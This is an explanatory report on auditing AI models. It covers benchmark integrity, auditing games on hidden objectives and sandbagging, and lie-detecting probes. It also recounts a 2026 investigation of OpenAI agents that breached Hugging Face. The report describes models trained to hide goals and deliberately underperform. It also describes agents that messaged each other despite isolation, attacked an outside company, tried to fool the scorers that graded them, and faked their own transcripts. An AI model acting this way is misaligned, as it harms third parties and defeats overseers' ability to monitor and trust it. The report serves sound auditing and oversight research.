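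### The same weights at different hosts

Many companies sell access to open-weight models that they run on their own servers. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a later edition of the mathematics exam used to test R1. In the chart Willison reproduced, the model's median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at the lowest-scoring host. *Token Arena* (2026) found a smaller range of 9.5 points across 19 services that offered the same model.

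Moonshot AI said in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its open-weight model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check this. It therefore published a test that sends a fixed set of requests to a vendor and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. The test checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, at the right time and in the right format.

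Moonshot later extended the checks to images, long mathematical answers and programming. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it says that differences between its own service and other vendors' services are widespread, and blames many of the strange scores on wrong sampling settings. Moonshot competes with these vendors for customers, so it has an interest in finding fault with them.

An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, found much the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports 218 valid tool calls in his first run, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. For security reasons, vLLM had ignored a setting that adds a marker where the assistant's reply begins. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also mishandled empty messages, which put stray code into the prompt. After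 repairs, the model made about 1,000 valid calls.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which is not part of the weights. A vendor can therefore download Kimi K2, run it without bugs and still offer a less reliable service than Moonshot does.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that hosts may also add safety filters, pass requests to a related model, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. *DiFR* (2025) found that five hosts of a small Llama model diverged to varying degrees from a reference copy, but warns that harmless choices, such as formatting prompts differently, can cause such differences. Unless a host can prove which model answered, an auditor's result applies only to the service she tested.

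### Public and secret test questions

Publishing the questions makes a test easier to check but also lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was public, so OpenAI could audit it in February 2026. OpenAI found that some of the scoring programs rejected correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

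Epoch AI instead kept most of FrontierMath's problems secret. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test's development, and that this became public only when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Outsiders could not inspect most of the problems, and Epoch AI did not correct the errors in 42% of them until June 2026. An auditor who agreed to keep the problems secret could have looked for such errors earlier without spoiling the test.

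ARC Prize divides its games into public ones for practice, semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and private ones that only a few trusted parties can access. The semi-private games have to pass through the model companies' servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep these games, but concedes that some may leak over time, and it plans a new version of the test roughly every year.

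New questions can also show how much a model's score on old ones was inflated. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the models might have learned about these flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%. Earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

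### What a rival can test

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company used the other's developer interface and relaxed some of its own external safety filters for the other.

This was enough to find harmful behaviour. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude hold long simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and planning terrorist attacks when their instructions encouraged cooperation, and a direct request was usually enough. A ChatGPT user might not have got the same answers, because the product can have filters that Anthropic did not test.

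Comparisons between the companies' models were less reliable. Anthropic had built its harness for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using tools in about 6% of transcripts. The harness also discarded the models' reasoning between turns, as ARC Prize's did a year later. Claude succeeded more often than OpenAI's models in a test of covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the harness.

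In tests reported by OpenAI (2025), Claude seemed to resist one set of jailbreaks slightly less well than o3. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the transcripts and found that the automatic grader had marked many of Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. They concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. If they had seen only the scores, they would have reported a weakness that Claude probably did not have.

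Access was also unequal, since OpenAI could quote the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety work because they require a lot of coordination and experience with unfamiliar models. They think publishing test materials could help more people, though anything published may end up in the next model's training data.

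## Auditing games: what auditors find with and without weights and training data

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, nobody had a list of the models' real faults, so nobody could tell how many the testers had missed. An auditing game starts with a known fault. One team trains it into a model, and a second team, which isn't told what it is, tries to find it. If the organisers give several teams different kinds of access, they can also compare how much each kind helps.

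### Anthropic's game of March 2025

Reward models score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and a language model can learn to exploit their flaws instead of giving good answers. For the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to exploit these flaws and hide that objective.

1. It wrote documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models and trained the model on them. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong.
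2. It trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws in its answers. The model then also exploited the other five, which it knew only from the documents, so it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits.
3. It trained the model not to reveal this aim when questioned.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. The three teams that received the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model through an interface and did not find it.

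The winning teams combined close reading of the model's odd answers with searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. An auditor who notices chocolate in a strange recipe can check which features were active when the model added it, then look for training documents that activate the same features. Those documents describe the flaw in plain English. A team with only the interface might also notice the chocolate, but it would have no documents connecting it to the model's other odd habits, and questioning the model would not produce an explanation.

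The game doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because three teams had both and one had neither. The data probably contributed a great deal, since it contained the answer. To measure the two separately, Anthropic would have needed a team with the weights alone and another with the data alone.

### Weights without training data

Auditors in a later game had the weights but not the training data. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability and so could appear harmless on a weapons test. The UK's AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. Some of those three had distracting behaviours, such as switching languages.

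The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, and the one model they thought fit to deploy was sandbagging. Detectors that read internal activity would have improved the verdicts somewhat, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them, and harmless behavior sometimes triggered them.

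The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models, and got two of the five right. Their best method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full ability of one sandbagging model. The auditors ran out of time to try it on the other, but a later analysis showed that it worked there too. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been.

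In a weapons test, a developer may not need to decide whether a model has been sandbagging, because they can train it first and then measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the short term. An auditor can do the same without a copy of the weights if the company offers fine-tuning through an interface, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

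People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Four models had each behaviour: two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model received milder training against confessing and the other received tougher training.

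The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It never received the training data.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
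| Letting the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed a second AI model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to use the same techniques unaided, it did no better than with ordinary chat, mainly because it used them rarely or badly.

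These tools count as black-box, but the auditor must be able to remove or change the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, which a normal chat window doesn't allow. Many commercial interfaces insert these markers themselves, so anyone proposing tiers of access would have to specify whether black-box access includes control over them.

Having the model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates of up to 86.6%. Such a model may write something like the documents it trained on, giving the agent a rough copy of the training data without access to the data itself. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

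Tools that read internal activity helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. For the easier of the models trained on documents, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The honesty tool hindered the audits because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

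A more skilled auditor might have ignored these false confessions, so the success rates partly reflect how well a small model uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also point to research by Julian Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The comparison revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than prompting did. To use this method, an auditor needs an earlier checkpoint as well as the finished model.

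### Three audits with varying resources

Goyal and colleagues replaced the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that learns an audit task from examples. They varied how much of the audited model the probe received, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had, using the parameter count as their measure of the auditor's computing power.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
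|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe judges | How far a model's average decisions differ between two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) |
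| Access, from least to most | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Queries | 4 to 100 | 1 to 1,400 per model | 100 to 3,000 |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,186 to 30,000 |

If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, its fairness gap is 0.15. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

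This is plausible because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's decisions. The auditor can already see those decisions, and looking inside the model does not give her a larger sample of them. If she simply compares the averages, the standard error can be as high as √(0.25/2 + 0.25/2) = 0.5 with two queries from each group. With fifty from each group, it is at most √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1.

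Access mattered much more for manipulated answers. Suppose the lender's model rejects an applicant, but the developer instead shows the auditor the model's approval of a similar applicant. The auditor sees only "approved", which could be a genuine decision. Goyal and colleagues measure success as the chance that the probe rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With decisions alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries.

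The raw score, which shows how confident the model was, added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still contains details of the applicant that later layers no longer contain.

The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the developer chose a substitute for which the model had similar confidence. When the developer instead chose the closest applicant with the opposite decision, the model had low confidence on nearly all the substitutes, and the raw score was enough to catch almost every manipulation.

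### When data can replace access

In the third task, a system prompt told language models either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the models then judged whether statements were true or false. The probe received the user's question and the model's reply, but not the system prompt. The scores below are for the largest probe, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
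|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Some of these resources can replace each other. The probe scored 0.847 with word probabilities and 560 transcripts, but needed 1,800 transcripts to reach 0.850 without the probabilities. An auditor who cannot get word probabilities could therefore ask for about three times as many transcripts instead. More transcripts can similarly make up for missing layers. The probe scored 0.971 with all six layers and 300 transcripts, and 0.974 with only the layer nearest the output and 1,000 transcripts.

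More transcripts did not make up for lacking the hidden layer nearest the output. A probe with that layer scored 0.924 with 100 transcripts, while a probe without it scored 0.904 with 3,000. A larger probe also could not make up for missing word probabilities. With 3,000 transcripts, the largest probe scored 0.863 on reply text alone, while the smallest scored 0.875 with the probabilities. In the fairness audit, by contrast, a large probe with 100 queries was already quite accurate from decisions alone, so the auditor could use computing power in place of access.

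The amount of data needed to make up for missing hidden-layer access may differ from one language model to another. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities were about as useful as 180 that also came with a hidden layer. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored only 0.884, while the probe reached 0.983 with one layer and 100 transcripts. A regulator that based its access rule on tests of Mistral might let companies provide more data instead of hidden-layer access for models where that doesn't work.

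### Why more access failed on new kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues next tested the trained probes on three kinds of lie absent from their training data. In two, a user states a harmful purpose and asks about a hazardous subject, and the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one. In the third, the model gives a false description of its own character. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

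| New kind of lie | Model | Reply text only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong answer | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| False self-description | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Full access beat reply text alone in every row, but adding access did not always raise the score. When the lie was a wrong answer choice, adding word probabilities raised the Llama probe's score to 0.570, but adding the hidden layers as well lowered it to 0.492, about as good as guessing. With full access, using more data also lowered the average score over all the new tests, from 0.701 with 300 transcripts to 0.668 with 3,000.

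The likely cause is overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't apply elsewhere. In those examples, every lie followed an instruction to deceive. The model's hidden layers may have contained traces of that instruction, and the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. The probe could also find many more accidental patterns in a hidden layer, which gave it 256 numbers per reply, than in word probabilities, which gave it only eight. The Llama results fit this explanation, because the probe lost least on false self-descriptions, where the system prompt could also tell the model to lie.

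Even Qwen's score of 0.870 may overstate what the probe had learned. Every lie in that test denied knowledge, while most honest replies admitted it, so a probe could score well by recognising denials. When Goyal and colleagues compared only replies that denied knowledge, the score fell to 0.624, though only 47 of those replies were honest.

An auditor faces the same problem when she looks for a kind of deception nobody has seen. She can train a detector on lies she asks a model to tell, and it may perform almost perfectly on them. She should also test the detector on lies that arise in another way before she relies on it.

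### Planted faults and forewarned auditors

Organisers have to plant a fault to know the right answer, but planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerged gradually over months of training might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues describe a way in which planted faults may instead be harder to find. Their models never had to reason about whether to sandbag, so an auditor could not find plans to do so in their chain of thought.

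Much of the evidence also comes from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues used it for their main results, both sandbagging models in the final game were based on it, and it was one of the four language models in the lie test. The classifiers in the other two audits by Goyal and colleagues had only 865 parameters each, so those results may not apply to a frontier model.

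In most of these games, the auditors could also assume there was something to find. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and the agent had ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would flag a model without one. Suppose 5 of 100 real models have a hidden fault, and an auditor flags 80% of the faulty models but also 30% of the sound ones. The auditor will flag 4 faulty models and about 28 sound ones, so only about one in eight flagged models will be faulty. The sandbagging game did include models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors lost mostly because they wrongly flagged some of them.

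### Is black-box access insufficient?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a model will probably miss faults that appear only in rare circumstances, because she can't try every input and has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the auditor's tests can also train the model to pass them without removing the underlying fault.

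White-box access gives an auditor more methods. She can calculate which small change to a prompt would push the model most towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes at random. She can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also think that a model's internal activity can provide evidence that a fault is absent. They give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no detector could tell from the model's internal activity whether users had said they were conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them.

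*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box audits. It treats querying the model as the minimum an audit needs and points out that the outputs show how the system would behave in use. The same test also works on models with different internal designs, and the company has to reveal less.

The games support Casper and colleagues' claim that ordinary querying can miss serious faults. The interface-only team failed in March 2025, and the agent in *AuditBench* missed nearly two-thirds of the planted behaviours when it could only chat. In the test of manipulated answers, even unlimited decisions would not have helped. But an auditor who wants to measure a fairness gap gains more from additional queries than from seeing inside the model.

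The evidence that white-box access improves audits is more mixed. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box method, so in principle the extra access cannot hurt, but she has limited time and may trust the wrong tool, as the agent did when it followed up false confessions. Fine-tuning has the best support because it brought out hidden abilities that prompting had missed.

The results on new kinds of lie weaken the argument about absence. Llama's probe had access to six hidden layers but could not recognise wrong answers as lies. An auditor who took this as evidence of honesty would have been mistaken, because Llama was lying and the probe had learned to detect something else. The absence of a signal is good evidence only if the auditor has tried many detectors and shown that they work on comparable cases.

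Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box material, including training data, so they can trace a fault to its source. Anthropic's teams may have traced a fault this way when they found the documents about reward models. Of the four studies described here, only Anthropic's game gave auditors the training data, and every team that had the data also had the weights. None of these games tested how much an auditor could find with the training data and only a simple interface.

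## The Hugging Face investigation: what outsiders needed to reconstruct an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody knew the right answer in this investigation, whereas the organisers of an auditing game can tell the auditors whether they were right. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free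 access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### The seven questions

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, the last of them at OpenAI's request.

| Question | Short answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not meant for release, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public | Transcripts, OpenAI's statements |
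| What had the agents been told to do? | Solve hacking tasks from a test called ExploitGym, using only a specified flaw | Transcripts |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up their main message board on 8 July and began the main attack on 11 July | Messages, transcripts |
| How did they reason? | They often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway | Chain of thought |
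| Did they hide their actions? | They often tried to get round automated checks, but rarely tried to deceive people | Transcripts, chain of thought |
| Did they work together? | Yes, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Messages |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, partly because many of its tasks were impossible | Transcripts, an estimate by the test's authors |

OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how well OpenAI had responded. METR had proposed the first two as subjects for such inquiries a day before the agreement and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

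The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on some important points. OpenAI says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. The alert fell within the agreed period, but the investigators could not assess how OpenAI had handled it.

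### Three visits

OpenAI planned a visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | 285 | 1.2 million | A fuller draft, with a warning that most of the agents' activity was missing |
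| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The published findings |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much that search missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators identified the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, then collected a fuller set with a simple search for every agent that had used the board.

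With the fuller set, the investigators identified the likely author of 99 messages in a new sample of 100. If missing agents had written 5% of all messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. This supports METR's claim that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The investigators could use the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete because OpenAI had handed over nearly all of the board.

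On the last visit, the investigators discovered that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. A report based on the two planned days would have missed the faked transcripts and misidentified PHASEONE.

### What the investigators could not ask the model

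The investigators could not query the internal research model. METR reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could not use it either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is reasonable, but it meant the investigators could only read records of what the agents had already done. They could not repeat the test with one condition changed, such as telling a new group of agents that nobody would check how they found their answers, to see whether those agents still attacked outside systems. OpenAI says it has kept the weights in restricted storage, so someone could still run this experiment in a better-isolated environment.

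### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 transcripts if each were only that long. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check.

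METR found several faults in the analysis agents' work. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description, and an analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent played the episode down because other agents had approved the change.

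Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. A model from another company would have given a more independent analysis, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its transcripts. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises would avoid that problem, but the model would be less capable.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

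The agents' motive shows what each kind of evidence can contribute. Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and return a secret code as proof. The messages show that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the codes without using the flaw. But they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained this way.

The transcripts connect the messages to individual agents and show the order of events. Hundreds of agents were already looking for ways to fool the scorer when they turned to Hugging Face. Their chain of thought shows what they hoped to find there. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% gave the scorer as their main reason, and about 30% gave solutions or records.

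METR understands that OpenAI never used the scoring check the agents feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. An investigator could not have learned this from the agents' messages or chain of thought, because the agents didn't know it. An investigator needs the scoring code, or staff who know how it works. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One suggested that the agents cooperated so readily because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to test this.

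OpenAI gives a different motive in its technical report. It says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal answers. It also describes attempts to trick the scorer, but does not give them as the reason for the attack.

METR's account better explains why agents that already had the codes kept going. It is also supported by OpenAI's own finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. An agent that thinks its task is impossible has little reason to look for a solution. But METR did not check the classification of motives carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might also show how the scorer works. The split of 60% to 30% is therefore only a rough estimate.

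What a developer should fix depends on which explanation is correct. Hiding the answers better would not stop an agent whose goal is to learn about the scorer, but removing impossible tasks would help in either case.

Chain of thought is limited evidence of motive, because a model may not write down everything that influences its actions, but it is stronger evidence of what the agents knew. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In its search, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

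### Can investigators trust the transcripts?

The two reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which an agent had faked the record of a command or its result. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors used a different log from the one METR received, but neither report establishes whether they did. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

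All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. More careful ones might have escaped notice, and the automated search missed a fake by the agent that had started the message board. An investigator therefore needs a second record from machines the agents cannot reach.

The victim's records can provide a similar check. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. This helped establish that the companies were investigating the same incident.

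### Redactions and OpenAI's comments

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures, details about interruptions to the agents' runs, and part of the explanation of how it had trained and used the internal research model. This last omission makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether other models might behave the same way.

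METR marked many of the redactions in the text. It states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers cannot verify this, but they at least know that METR considered whether important material was missing.

OpenAI commented on several drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive claims.

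The admission lets readers allow for a gentler tone, but they can't tell which passages were softened. If METR had published OpenAI's comments with its replies, readers could have judged the changes themselves. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if companies refuse. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back.

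### What to save before anyone asks

Some evidence was already missing or doubtful when the investigators arrived. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that hosted an earlier message board, and METR reports that this erased the board's messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, so copies may still exist, but METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the system to edit the board, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did.

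The transcripts also lacked the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test of this method, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. METR does not know why many agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at about the same time on 12 July. It could have found out from a log of why each run ended.

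| Evidence | What it can show | Must the developer save it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts with chain of thought, including those of agents that seem uninvolved | What each agent did and what reasons it gave | Yes, because a new run will produce different ones |
| Messages and shared files | How agents worked together | Yes, with regular copies where agents cannot alter them |
| Times of actions, and why each run ended | The order of events | Yes, because later estimates can be wrong |
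| Network and machine logs | Whether the transcripts are accurate | Yes, outside the agents' reach |
| The exact model, harness, instructions and scoring code | Whether changing one condition changes the behaviour | Yes, because later versions may behave differently |
| Training records and earlier checkpoints | When the behaviour first appeared | Yes, because routine clean-ups may delete them |
| Alerts and staff decisions | What the company knew, and when | Yes, because people forget or leave |
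| The victim's logs | Whether the developer's account is accurate | The victim must save them, so the developer has to warn it quickly |
| An explanation of how the developer selected the data | What may be missing | No, if the full data survive |
| Interviews with staff | How the systems work and why people acted as they did | No, but early interviews are more reliable |

Stopping an attack can destroy evidence, because responders need to shut agents down and clean the affected machines, but they can often copy a machine's storage before erasing it. The copies may contain stolen passwords and private data, as the agents' messages did here, so the developer should encrypt the copies and let investigators read them under supervision.

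## METR's assessment of Anthropic: broad access for the auditor, little evidence for the public

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let METR publish 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Ten weeks later, on 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR is concerned that if AI systems greatly speed up the development of better ones, extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly.

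### What METR saw

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and reports that they took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. The project is separate from METR's embedded team at Anthropic, which a later section describes.

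Anthropic redacted the detailed list of the data it provided. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the summary that METR published in its place. The summary includes headcount, the amount of code that staff merged, spending on AI agents, and records of which employees contributed to which advances. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below pairs the main kinds of data with METR's public findings and lists what a reader would need to check those findings.

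| Data METR saw | What METR concluded in public | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of internal models, with sample tasks and answers | Scores are growing about 1.9 times as fast as before | The tests, the harness and the full outputs |
| Computing power used in training | Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration | The figures for each model |
| Efficiency of algorithms, data and chips | No significant bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | The figures over time, and METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |
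| Staff surveys | Staff report very large gains, which are hard to interpret | The questions and all the answers |
| About 15 interviews, and documents on research done by AI alone | AI mostly assists people, with early signs of independent contributions | Interview notes and the documents |

The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore compare Anthropic's records with one another but could not repeat a test. OpenAI had roughly tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, so an improvement in Anthropic's harness could similarly look like faster progress in its models. The sample tasks and answers might have helped METR notice such a change, but not measure its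 effect.

### How METR reached 1.9

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models grew before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

If Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year in the earlier period, a result of 1.9 would mean that they now gain 19. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would mean a gain of 15 to 28 points a year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also expressed the result in time, saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

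The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

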